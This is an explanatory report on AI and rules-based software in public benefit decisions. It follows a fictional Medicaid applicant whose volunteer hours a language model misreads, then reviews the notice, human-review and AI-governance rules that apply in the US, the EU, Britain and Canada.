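# Explanations and mandatory human review in automated benefit decisions

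## How a benefit decision is made and where AI enters it

Public benefits are the money, food, health cover and care that governments provide to people who meet legal conditions. In the United States they include Medicaid, which pays for health care for people on low incomes, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which pays for groceries, and unemployment insurance, which replaces part of a lost wage. For each programme, an agency has to decide, in a very large number of individual cases, whether a person meets the conditions and how much that person should get.

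Agencies have used computers for this work for decades. Most of the older software applies fixed rules that people wrote in advance. Newer systems use past cases to estimate how likely a new case is to contain a mistake, and agencies now also use language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to read documents and draft letters. Any of these can contribute to an adverse decision, which is one that denies, cuts, suspends or ends a benefit, or demands money back. Two safeguards commonly apply when that happens: the agency must tell the claimant (anyone who applies for or receives a benefit) the reasons for the decision in words the claimant can use, and a human must review the decision.

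### One claim from application to correction

Denise Hale is a fictional applicant subject to real rules. She is 47, has no children, and lives in a state that has expanded Medicaid to nearly all low-income adults. She applies in August 2027. In July she worked 60 hours at a garden centre for $9 an hour and volunteered for 25 hours at a food pantry.

Denise has to pass an income test and a work test. The income limit for her group was $22,025 a year for a single person in 2026, according to Families USA's *Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements* (2026), and she earns about $6,500. The work test, which federal law calls "community engagement", begins in January 2027. ANCOR's *Toplines Analysis* (2026) lists several ways to pass it, including half-time study, a mix of activities totaling 80 hours in a month, or a monthly income of at least 80 times the federal minimum wage. At $7.25 an hour,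 the required income is $580. Denise earned $540 in July, which is $40 too little, but she passes on hours because her 60 and 25 hours add up to 85.

The applicant starts with an online form. Software can check it for blank answers, send follow-up questions, or use a chatbot to explain what information is needed.

Next the state looks for proof without asking Denise. *Medicaid Program Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026), the interim rule from CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, requires states to try this first. They must search payroll data, the records of other agencies such as the SNAP office, college enrolment data, and the past year's medical claims. A program can run the search, or a worker can do it by hand. The search finds Denise's $540 in wages but no record of her volunteering at the pantry. This is normal for volunteers. State officials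 told Tolbert, Diana and colleagues (2026), in *An Early Look at Policy Decisions as States Get Ready*, that they probably could not get data on most volunteer activities.

So the state sends Denise a notice of noncompliance. She has 30 calendar days to show that she meets the requirement or that it does not apply to her. She uploads a pay stub and a photograph of the pantry's handwritten timesheet.

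A language model extracts the numbers. New Mexico plans to use AI for pay stubs, volunteer timesheets and class schedules, according to Kiowa County Press' *New Mexico one of handful of states using AI*. In Denise's case, the model misreads the handwritten 25 as 15. The figure goes to a rules engine, software that applies eligibility rules written by people and does not learn from data. The engine's code has no errors, but it adds 60 and the misread 15, finds that 75 is below the required 80, and returns a fail.

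The decision then needs a legal ground, which is the programme's rule together with the facts that meet or fail to meet it. Depending on the state's arrangements, either the software issues a denial itself or a caseworker sees and confirms it first.

Denise then receives a notice, the written message that tells a claimant of a decision, its reasons and how to appeal. CMS requires the notice to state the specific reasons. In many systems an internal reason code triggers a stock sentence, though a language model could also draft the letter. Denise's letter says "You did not meet the community engagement requirement," which gives her no information beyond the denial itself. If she had already been on Medicaid and failed the test at renewal, the state would have had to send her the notice at least 10 days before her coverage ended.

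She can appeal by asking for a fair hearing, the US name for an administrative appeal before an official who did not make the decision. Software may group her appeal with similar ones or summarise the file for the hearing official. If the summary repeats "15 volunteer hours", the error reaches that official too.

If the official opens the photograph, sees 25, and reverses the denial, somebody still has to correct the record, start Denise's coverage, and find out whether the model misread other timesheets from the same pantry. Denise could skip the appeal and apply again, which the rule allows at any time. That might get her insured sooner, but nobody would learn about the misreading.

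### Four kinds of system and their errors

The rules engine in Denise's case applied the rule correctly to a wrong number. A rules engine can also fail because a programmer coded the rule wrongly. If the code tested each activity against 80 hours separately instead of adding them up, everyone in the state who reaches 80 hours only by combining a part-time job with volunteering would fail. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a guide to human oversight of benefits software, names this risk and two others: faulty input data that a person might have noticed, and the loss of anyone able to apply judgement to an unusual case. Human caseworkers misapply rules too, but according to the guide, a software error harms more people and its cause is harder to find, contest and repair. Sixteen states plan to rely on Deloitte, their existing contractor, for the changes that work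 requirements make necessary. Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout* (2026) notes that errors in the company's earlier Medicaid eligibility algorithms prompted complaints to the Federal Trade Commission.

Other systems produce a risk score, a number from a statistical model that estimates how likely a case is to contain error or fraud. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, 2026) reports that Nevada has spent about $1 million on such a system for SNAP, and that workers there open the highest-scoring cases first. The model cannot observe errors directly, so it relies on proxies, which are features that accompanied errors in the past. A proxy is weak when honest cases share it. For example, reported income that changes every month can result from careless reporting or from work shifts that change every week.

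Weak proxies also appear outside risk scores. People who are "medically frail" are exempt from the Medicaid work requirement, and 32 states told Tolbert and colleagues that they plan to identify them from Medicaid claims data, using diagnosis codes on bills as a proxy for illness. But new applicants have no Medicaid bills, however ill they are, and officials expected the data to be missing for many new enrollees even at their first six-month renewal.

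A third group of systems sets an amount. An assessor scores what a disabled person can do unaided, and a formula turns the answers into weekly hours of home care. The claimant usually qualifies, and the dispute is over how much. Arkansas used such a formula to cut care hours for thousands of people. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued the state, told Axios in *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that officials had made no projection of how large the cuts would be. He said that for the first year and a half of use, the state had nobody on staff who could explain how the algorithm worked. This is one side's account, since De Liban opposed the state in court, and he also co-wrote *Rethinking the Loop*. Without such an explanation, a wrong amount is harder to detect than a wrong denial for "income too high", which a caseworker can check against the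 claimant's income. To see that 32 hours should have been 46, the caseworker would have to know what the formula counts and how heavily.

Language models read documents, summarise files, answer questions and draft notices. According to Stanford Health Policy's summary of their article, Michelle Mello and Himaja Nagireddy consider these models good at pulling specific facts out of messy material such as a scanned pay stub, provided that uncertain cases go to a person. They regard medical frailty as a much riskier task, because it requires judging whether a condition significantly impairs someone's ability to work. The error peculiar to these models is inventing statements. A model drafting Denise's notice might write, plausibly but falsely, that she failed to return her timesheet. Earlier in the process, a claimant who follows a chatbot's wrong advice may lose the benefit or be accused of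 fraud, as Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban point out.

### Deciding, recommending and flagging

How the agency uses a system matters more to Denise than what kind of system it is. The same model could deny her claim outright, recommend that a caseworker deny it, or only flag her file for closer review.

*The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) ranks the uses of AI in an unemployment claim by their probable influence on the outcome. Text recognition and document summaries are near the low end. Flagging claims as suspected fraud ranks much higher. Higher still is a preliminary decision that a human adjudicator reviews, followed by "auto-adjudication", where the system decides alone. Under that last arrangement, the system at Michigan's unemployment agency wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud in two years, Blake reports, and when the state later reviewed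 22,000 of the system's fraud findings, 93 percent involved no fraud.

Martin and colleagues argue that safeguards should grow with a system's autonomy, and that imposing all of them on every tool used in a case is a mistake. The delays and errors in existing benefit systems lend their argument some support. Before the pandemic, states paid 97 percent of first unemployment benefits on time; when applications surged, the figure fell below 60 percent. Nearly half of SNAP denials in 2022 were wrong or lacked proper notice, and human staff made those decisions. But if caseworkers make mistakes that often on their own, having one review the software's output does little to guarantee a correct decision.

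Most agencies prefer to describe their systems as recommending decisions, since a person signs the decision. This arrangement is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. If the screen already shows "not met", a caseworker with a long queue has to find a reason to disagree.

In Nevada, West Virginia and Michigan, an AI assistant reviews SNAP cases before approval and flags some of them. Officials in all three states say that caseworkers make the decisions. Nevada also says its tool has caused no wrongful denials or delays, but this claim comes from the state that chose to buy the system, and a denial that began with a flag is hard to recognise afterwards.

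Suppose Denise also applies for SNAP and her uneven pay gives her a high score. A worker asks for eight more weeks of pay stubs and a letter from the garden centre. Her manager misses the deadline for the letter, and the worker closes the case for missing paperwork. Nobody would have asked for the letter without the score, although no software decided or recommended anything. The notice will give "failure to provide verification" as the reason and leave out the score, and the agency's statistics will count the case as one where the claimant did not cooperate.

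### Why agencies are adopting these systems now

The Medicaid work requirement is the largest new source of casework. It applies to roughly 20 million people in 43 states, counting the District of Columbia. States must check each person at application and then at least every six months, up from one required renewal a year. Officials in eight states gave Tolbert and colleagues estimates that data matching could settle the cases of 60 to 80 percent of current enrollees subject to the requirement. If those shares held for all 20 million people, four to eight million would need a document, a form or a caseworker at every check.

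Few states are hiring to match. In the same survey, in early 2026, 14 states said they would add staff capacity and nine said they had no such plans. Six intended to use AI, and another 21 had not decided. Among the six, the most common planned uses were reading documents and improving data matches, and three planned to use AI to deal with claimants directly.

CMS has since offered states an optional grace period through June 30, 2027 to test and improve their eligibility systems, as Landi (2026) reported in *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*. States have until December 11, 2026 to say whether they will take it. According to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026), those that do must still run the checks but need not cut anyone off. The pause therefore gives them a rare chance to compare a system's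 failures with the facts before anyone loses coverage.

SNAP puts a different pressure on states, because those with high payment error rates will soon have to pay part of the cost of benefits. Its work requirements have also already expanded. Participation fell 14 percent between June 2025 and August 2026, faster than forecasters expected. In Arizona it fell by about half, which state officials attributed to their struggle to put the new requirements in place.

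### Why a reason and a reviewer need each other

If Denise's notice had replaced the stock sentence with "For July we counted 60 hours of paid work and 15 hours of volunteering, 75 in total; you need 80," she would spot the error in seconds and know which document to send. With the stock sentence, she has a right to appeal but no idea what to dispute. She may well conclude that volunteering does not count and give up.

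The caseworker is in the same position as the claimant. If the screen shows only "not met", she can either agree or redo the whole case, and a busy caseworker will agree. If it shows the 15 next to the photograph of the timesheet, she can check it in a moment. Meaningful human review requires a reviewer with the authority, information, time and competence to change the decision, and the explanation can supply the information. A plausible but wrong explanation is worse than a bare "not met". If the model had given "timesheet not received" as the reason, she and the claimant would both look for a missing document instead of checking the number.

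Explanations also depend on review, because a precise reason is of little use to Denise if nobody who can change the decision reads her reply. The reviewer, in turn, needs to hear from claimants, since some of the facts are in no database. Denise and the pantry both know that she worked 25 hours in July, but the state can only find out by asking one of them the right question.

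## Finding the rules that apply in the United States

No single American statute sets out what a benefits agency must explain to a claimant, or when a person must check a computer's decision. The duties come from the Constitution, the regulations of each benefit programme, federal policy on AI, and state law, and an agency should check them in that order. Nearly all of Denise's enforceable rights come from the constitutional rules and the notice regulations, although neither mentions AI. The federal AI policy is far more specific about software, but it does not bind the state office that handled her claim.

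### Constitutional due process

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from taking a person's property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court applied that protection to welfare payments. New York City was stopping payments before offering a full hearing. The Court held that the hearing had to come first, because a poor family that wrongly loses its welfare has nothing to live on while it appeals.

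*Goldberg* also set out what the process must include. The agency must give timely notice with detailed reasons. The recipient must be able to appear in person, present evidence, question opposing witnesses and bring a lawyer, although the state need not pay for one. The person who decides must be impartial, must rely only on the law and the evidence from the hearing, and must give reasons. An official therefore cannot uphold a termination simply because "the system found her ineligible". The agency has to present the facts behind that result, such as the timesheet, at the hearing, where the recipient can dispute them.

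*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) limited the ruling. George Eldridge had lost his Social Security disability benefits, and the Court decided that he had no right to an evidentiary hearing beforehand. Disability insurance does not depend on poverty, the decisions rest largely on doctors' written reports, and Eldridge had already had a chance to see the evidence and answer it in writing. To reach that result the Court weighed three factors, and courts still use them:

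1. the private interest that the government's action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Suppose Denise gets her Medicaid coverage, and at a renewal in 2028 the language model misreads another of the pantry's timesheets. The state's software then ends her coverage without a caseworker reviewing the case. Her interest in keeping it is strong because Medicaid, like the welfare in *Goldberg*, goes to people who cannot easily pay for a replacement.

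The software matters most to the second factor. A state that has never measured how often its model misreads handwriting has no evidence that the risk is low. Printing the counted hours in the notice, or having a caseworker compare the number with the photograph, would probably catch this error, and both safeguards are cheap. If the software rejected 10,000 people a month and each comparison took three minutes, the state would need 500 hours of work a month, or about three full-time employees. A court could well consider that a small expense for preventing wrongful losses of health cover. It might decide differently if the state could show that misreadings were very rare, or if the claimant demanded that a caseworker redo every case from the beginning.

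The Constitution does not require a person to review every automated termination before it takes effect. Whether review is required depends on error rates and costs, and an agency that has not collected those figures will have trouble defending itself. Courts can apply the same reasoning to the formula used to calculate a benefit amount, as in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a case about disability budgets in Idaho.

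Denise's first application has weaker constitutional protection than her renewal. In *Lyng v. Payne* (1986), the Supreme Court noted that it had never held that applicants, as opposed to people already receiving a benefit, have this protection. Several lower courts have extended it to applicants where the law gives officials no discretion to refuse someone who qualifies. For Medicaid and SNAP the question matters less, because the programme regulations give applicants notice and a hearing anyway.

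### Notice and hearing rules for Medicaid and SNAP

Federal agencies publish their binding rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR). For Medicaid, the main provision on notice content is 42 CFR 431.210. A notice must state what the agency intends to do and when, give "a clear statement of the specific reasons", and cite the regulation or change in law behind the action. It must also explain how to ask for a hearing and when coverage continues in the meantime. A companion section, 42 CFR 435.917, requires notices to be written in plain language.

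SNAP has separate notice rules for denying an application and for cutting an existing benefit. 7 CFR 273.10 requires a written denial notice that explains the basis for the denial and the household's right to a hearing, and gives a telephone number for the office. A notice of a benefit cut, under 273.13, must give the reason in easily understandable language and warn the household that it may have to repay benefits received during an unsuccessful appeal.

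| | Medicaid | SNAP |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citation in a notice of a cut | Required | Not on the federal list |
| Warning before a cut | At least 10 days, with exceptions | At least 10 days, with exceptions |
| Time to request a hearing | Set by the state, up to 90 days | 90 days |
| Benefits during the appeal | Generally continue if the claimant asks before the cut takes effect | Continue if the claimant asks within the notice period and the approved benefit period has not ended |
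| Evidence open to the claimant | The case file and the documents for the hearing | The case file and the documents for the hearing |
| Normal time for a decision | 90 days from the request | 60 days from the request |

These duties apply whether a clerk, a rules engine or a language model produced the result, with no threshold that a system must meet and no exemption for technology that is hard to explain. If a state buys a model that cannot supply a specific reason for a Medicaid denial, the state must still give the claimant one. CMS also requires state hearing systems to meet the standards of *Goldberg* (42 CFR 431.205), so a state cannot rely on *Mathews* to offer Medicaid claimants less.

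The regulation requires specific reasons that support the action, but the word "specific" leaves room for dispute. The better reading is that a notice must include the supporting facts, because a claimant cannot answer a reason that contains no facts about her. In Denise's case, the supporting fact was a count of 75 hours. A state could still argue that her letter gave the reason by naming the requirement she had failed. *Chianne D. v. Harris*, a case about Florida's Medicaid notices, concerns how much a state must tell people.

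The SNAP rules leave a different gap. "Failure to provide verification" was an accurate reason for closing Denise's case, but nothing in 273.10 or 273.13 expressly requires the state to add that a risk score prompted the request for the missing letter.

### The federal memo on AI

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies are run, issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memo usually known by its number, M-25-21. It replaced the Biden administration's M-24-10 of March 2024. Most of the new memorandum's safeguards apply only to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as a person's access to government services.

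The memo lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including deciding applications for critical federal benefits, checking continued eligibility, detecting fraud and imposing penalties. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must put that finding in writing. Having a human in the process does not by itself exclude a system from the category.

If a federal agency had handled Denise's Medicaid claim, the model that misread the timesheet would count as AI. Its output, the figure 15, was the only reason she failed, so it looks like a principal basis for the denial. The phrase is "*a* principal basis", and a decision can have more than one, so the agency would have a weak argument if it replied that the rules engine made the decision.

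The memo does not cover the rules engine. OMB's definition of AI excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", and the safeguards apply only to the AI component of a larger system. A miscoded 80-hour rule at a federal agency could therefore wrongly deny benefits to thousands of people without triggering any of the memo's requirements. M-24-10 had the same exclusion. This is a serious omission for benefits because so much eligibility software consists of hand-written rules.

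An agency could argue that the "principal basis" test doesn't cover a risk score that only triggers a review. The score in Denise's SNAP case set off the events that closed it, but the agency could say that the basis for closing it was the missing letter. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10) would have made that argument harder. Its definition also used "principal basis," but its list of presumed uses covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. M-25-21 used the narrower phrase, "principal basis," in both the definition and the list.

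Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies government AI at the Brookings Institution, called the definition "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that agencies would find it much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test would cover many more systems, including some that do little harm, but it would be harder to evade.

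The Office of Personnel Management has interpreted the category of high-impact AI in a way that supports the critics. OMB presumes that pre-employment screening is a high-impact use. Yet the office concluded in August 2026 that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). A benefits agency could use similar reasoning for a tool that "supports" a caseworker's denial.

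#### The seven minimum practices

For high-impact AI, a federal agency must:

1. test the system before using it;
2. write an impact assessment, with comments from a reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system;
3. monitor its performance and any harmful effects;
4. train the people who operate it;
5. provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
6. offer people affected by its decisions human review and a chance to appeal;
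7. give users and the public a way to comment.

If a system does not comply, the agency must stop using the AI.

The memo's sixth practice comes closest to addressing human review in individual cases. Agencies must give people affected by AI-enabled decisions "timely human review" and a chance to appeal negative impacts, "when appropriate". OMB does not set a deadline for "timely" review or define "appropriate". It also does not require that the reviewer see the evidence behind the outcome or have the authority to change it. Agencies may extend an existing appeal process, so an agency with an established appeals system, such as the Social Security Administration, may satisfy the practice without changing much.

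None of the seven practices requires agencies to tell people about a denial or explain it. M-24-10 did require agencies to notify individuals when AI led to an adverse decision about them, and to include contact details and any right of appeal. OMB listed the denial of benefits as an example of such a decision. In March 2025 a coalition led by the ACLU (2025), the civil liberties organisation, asked OMB to keep the requirement to notify "negatively affected individuals". OMB dropped the requirement a month later.

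M-24-10 did less to secure explanations than its reputation suggests, because it told agencies to follow their existing duties to explain and created no new one. A federal claimant whose programme requires reasons in its notices still has the same right to them. The loss of M-24-10 mainly affects people in processes with no notice rule of their own, and people who would want to know that AI played a part.

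M-25-21 also dropped two protections that bore on human review:

- **Opting out.** M-24-10 let people choose a human alternative where practicable, except where the AI served only to detect or investigate fraud, crime or cybersecurity incidents.
- **A substitute for an appeal.** Where an agency could not offer one, M-24-10 required some other form of human oversight.

M-25-21 also makes a smaller deletion, dropping M-24-10's requirement that training combat automation bias. It mentions only training in interpreting the output, acting on it and managing its risks.

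#### Waivers, pilots and enforcement

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the practices for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary with the justification, and recertify the waiver every year.

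Pilot programs are exempt from the minimum practices without a waiver if they are of "limited scale and duration", the agency's chief AI officer approves them, and participants can opt in or out when possible. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable. OMB sets no maximum number of claimants or months for a pilot. Its earlier memo, M-24-10, exempted controlled tests but had no comparable exemption for pilots, so a federal agency can now try a system on real claims with fewer safeguards than before.

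A claimant cannot enforce the memo directly. OMB states in a footnote that the memo governs agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights for the public. A person harmed by a federal system would have to rely on due process, the programme's statute and regulations, or general administrative law.

M-25-21 was still OMB's working policy in the autumn of 2026. A revised AI directive took effect in September at the Department of Homeland Security, which also runs federal disaster aid. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) notes that the directive's new language on sharing code follows the memo. On September 29, President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, so the new name does not change the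 scope of OMB's requirements.

An agency can weaken its own rules, which rank below the memo. The Homeland Security directive, for example, lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the officer can do so without independent review, public notice or an expiry date. The waiver must still be consistent with government-wide policy, which should keep OMB's minimum practices in place.

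### What agencies had done by April 2026

Federal agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put the minimum practices in place or stop using systems that lacked them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports on 28 agencies its journalists contacted. Among those most relevant to benefits, the Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses and had retired or pulled back four others. The Department of Labor reported full compliance, but its inventory listed just one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from records. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the parent department of CMS, had posted no update, and neither had the departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation and Homeland Security.

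At other agencies, assurances did not always match published records. NASA told the journalists that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses. The Department of Energy moved two deployed uses out of the high-impact category, which freed them from the requirements.

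Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI in their 2025 inventories and classed 445, about 12 percent, as high-impact. The inventories lacked some required information about safeguards for more than 85 percent of the deployed high-impact uses, so the public could not confirm that every safeguard was in place for most of these systems. A blank field does not prove that an agency skipped a test or offers no appeal, and some agencies corrected their inventories around the deadline.

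Brookings also matched uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Agencies separately listed 110 uses that were presumed high-impact but that they had decided were not, FedScoop reports. Some of those judgements may be right, since a benefits office can use a tool that plays no part in decisions. The Small Business Administration identified no high-impact uses, and its inspector general has since called for better classification, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

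Formal waivers have been rare. None of the roughly 20 agency compliance plans in FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* disclosed an approved waiver, and by April 2026 the Department of Energy was one of the few agencies using one. An agency has little need for a waiver if it can classify a system as outside the rules.

### The gap between federal policy and state decisions

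Full compliance with M-25-21 would not have helped Denise, because the memo applies only to federal agencies and to AI that others use on their behalf. States, and in some places counties, decide Medicaid and SNAP claims under their own administrative systems. CMS must follow the memo when it uses AI itself, but the memo does not require states to do so as a condition of running Medicaid. The federal government can impose duties on states through programme regulations, but the current regulations on notices and hearings contain no equivalent of the seven practices.

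In April 2024, HHS tried to narrow this gap with a plan advising state, local, tribal and territorial governments on using AI in the benefits it funds (HHS, 2024). HHS treated a tool as affecting rights whether it makes an eligibility decision alone or recommends one to a caseworker. It also warned that an agency can create automation bias by setting a pace that leaves no time for real review, or by penalising staff who question the software.

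The plan listed reading text from uploaded documents and summarising case files among the uses unlikely to affect rights or safety, but added that circumstances could change this. Denise's case shows why that qualification is needed, because the error that decided her claim came from a document reader.

HHS described its recommendations as "not mandatory". The Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees SNAP, issued a parallel framework in the same month for the nutrition programmes that states administer. Both documents followed President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and drew on OMB memo M-24-10. President Trump has revoked the order and OMB has replaced the memo, so the policies behind the advice are no longer in force. This hardly changes the advice's legal effect on states, because it never bound them. A state can still use either document as a checklist, but should not cite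 it as proof that the state meets current federal requirements.

### State laws on government AI

States can impose the duties that federal AI policy does not. New York came close to doing so with the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government (LOADinG) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024. As passed, the act barred state agencies from using automated decision-making to deliver public assistance without continuing, meaningful human review. Its definition of automated decision-making included software that applies predefined rules, so it would have covered the rules engines that OMB leaves out.

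New York amended the law in early 2025, shifting it towards an inventory of the state's AI systems, disclosure of automated tools used in employment decisions, and protections for state workers. A New York benefits agency should work from the amended text and not assume that the original human-review requirement still applies.

Other states have focused on tracking AI or disclosing it. A 2023 Connecticut law requires inventories and impact assessments for AI in state agencies. Texas requires government agencies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. A lawyer can learn from an inventory that a model exists, and Denise can learn from a disclosure that she is talking to a chatbot, but neither gives her the reason for a denial.

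Colorado's 2024 AI Act went further on that point. For an adverse decision in areas such as health care or essential government services, the original text required a statement of the principal reasons, a chance to correct wrong personal data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. Those provisions would have addressed Denise's problem almost exactly, but they applied to organisations "doing business" in Colorado, and it was arguable whether that included a state benefits office.

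Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the act with written reservations and asked legislators to revise it. They postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026, and continued to debate a replacement. An agency in Colorado therefore needs to check the current statute and its effective date before treating any of the 2024 duties as law. It should also check the separate rules that reserve certain benefit decisions for public employees, and any state law requiring a clinician to review an insurer's refusal of care.

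## Finding the rules that apply in the European Union, Britain and Canada

European law restricted automated decisions about individuals long before Colorado tried to. Britain inherited the European rule and has now rewritten it, and Canada has its own directive for federal departments. An agency in any of these places must work out what triggers the duty, what explanation it must give the claimant, and what its staff must do. The answers differ most when software produces a score or a recommendation and an official signs the decision.

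Ordinary benefits law applies alongside these rules. For example, Germany's social security code requires a written decision to give the essential facts and legal grounds, whether an official or a computer produced it, and that duty alone would have improved Denise's letter.

### The EU's data protection rule

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations in the EU handle personal data, including in automated systems that use hand-written rules rather than machine learning. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing or cutting a benefit has legal effects. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, treats the article as a prohibition, so it applies even if the claimant doesn't object.

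The three exceptions are when the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. A benefits agency will nearly always need a law, because someone who depends on the money can hardly refuse consent freely. Germany has a law that lets an authority issue a social security decision entirely by machine if nothing in the case calls for an official. The authority must still consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated procedure would miss, such as Denise's hours at the food pantry.

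The claimant's right to human review also depends on which exception the agency uses. For contracts and consent, Article 22 guarantees at least human intervention, a chance to express a view, and a way to contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, it requires only that the law contain "suitable measures" to protect the person, so the agency has to read the authorising statute to find out what a reviewer must do. If the decision uses health data, as most disability decisions do, the agency also needs explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

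An agency cannot avoid Article 22 merely by having an employee sign an automated decision. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require oversight by "someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision", and that person should consider all the relevant data. A clerk who is not allowed to depart from the system's output, or who sees only that output, does not meet that standard.

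#### When a score counts as the decision

The Court of Justice went further in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided on December 7, 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving her score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, the company told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that only the bank had made a decision.

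The Court disagreed, holding that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The judges also worried that counting only the bank's refusal would leave a gap in protection, because OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which had the information, and the bank lacked the information to give her one.

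The second argument is weaker for an agency that runs its own model, because the claimant can request all the information from the agency. But the Court's broad reading of "decision" does not depend on who owns the model, and many agencies buy their scores from contractors. A benefits office should assume that *SCHUFA* applies whenever its clerks nearly always follow the score.

The override rate, the share of system outputs that reviewers change before the decision is issued, could then become evidence in court. If clerks confirm 995 of every 1,000 recommended refusals, a claimant can argue that the score determines the decision. The agency can reply that its model is accurate and that its clerks have good reasons to agree with it, but the agency will need records showing that the clerks examined the files. The Court set no confirmation rate above which a score becomes decisive.

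A score that only selects a file for closer checking, as in Denise's SNAP case, is harder to classify. A Dutch court held in the *SyRI* case that a fraud-risk report significantly affects a person's private life, but it did not decide whether Article 22 covered such a report.

#### What the explanation must contain

Where Article 22 of the GDPR applies, Article 15 lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result. The Court largely settled the question in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on February 27, 2025.

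A mobile phone company refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun and Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every computational step would not be enough, because she could not use either to challenge the outcome.

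The words "actually applied" point to what this reference calls a faithful explanation, one that states what produced the output. This matters for systems that generate explanations separately from decisions, because a plausible account written afterwards by a language model would not qualify unless it matched what the system had done.

The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change in the facts that would have altered the outcome. Denise's explanation could read: "We counted 15 volunteer hours. With 20, you would have met the requirement."

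Dun and Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. The Court ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. A national law cannot automatically exclude the right to an explanation whenever a trade secret is involved. An agency that buys a model therefore needs a contract that lets it obtain and disclose enough information to explain each refusal.

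This right is still a poor substitute for reasons in the notice. The claimant has to ask for the information, and the agency has a month to answer, which can be extended by two more. A German claimant normally has one month to object to a benefit decision, so the explanation may arrive too late to help her write the objection.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to set out when automated decisions are allowed. The 2016 wording remains in force unless legislators adopt a change.

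### The EU's AI Act

The GDPR applies when automation makes the decision, while the AI Act also covers systems that help an official make it. The "high-risk" uses listed in Annex III to the Act include AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

#### The dates now in force

Most duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation took effect on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The legislators explained that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies that supervise compliance.

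Under the new schedule, the EU's rules for high-risk AI will apply to benefits systems from December 2, 2027. Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* also gives August 2, 2028, but that date is for AI built into products. The 2024 Act separately gave public authorities until August 2, 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply, so an agency has to know both what its system does and when it was first used.

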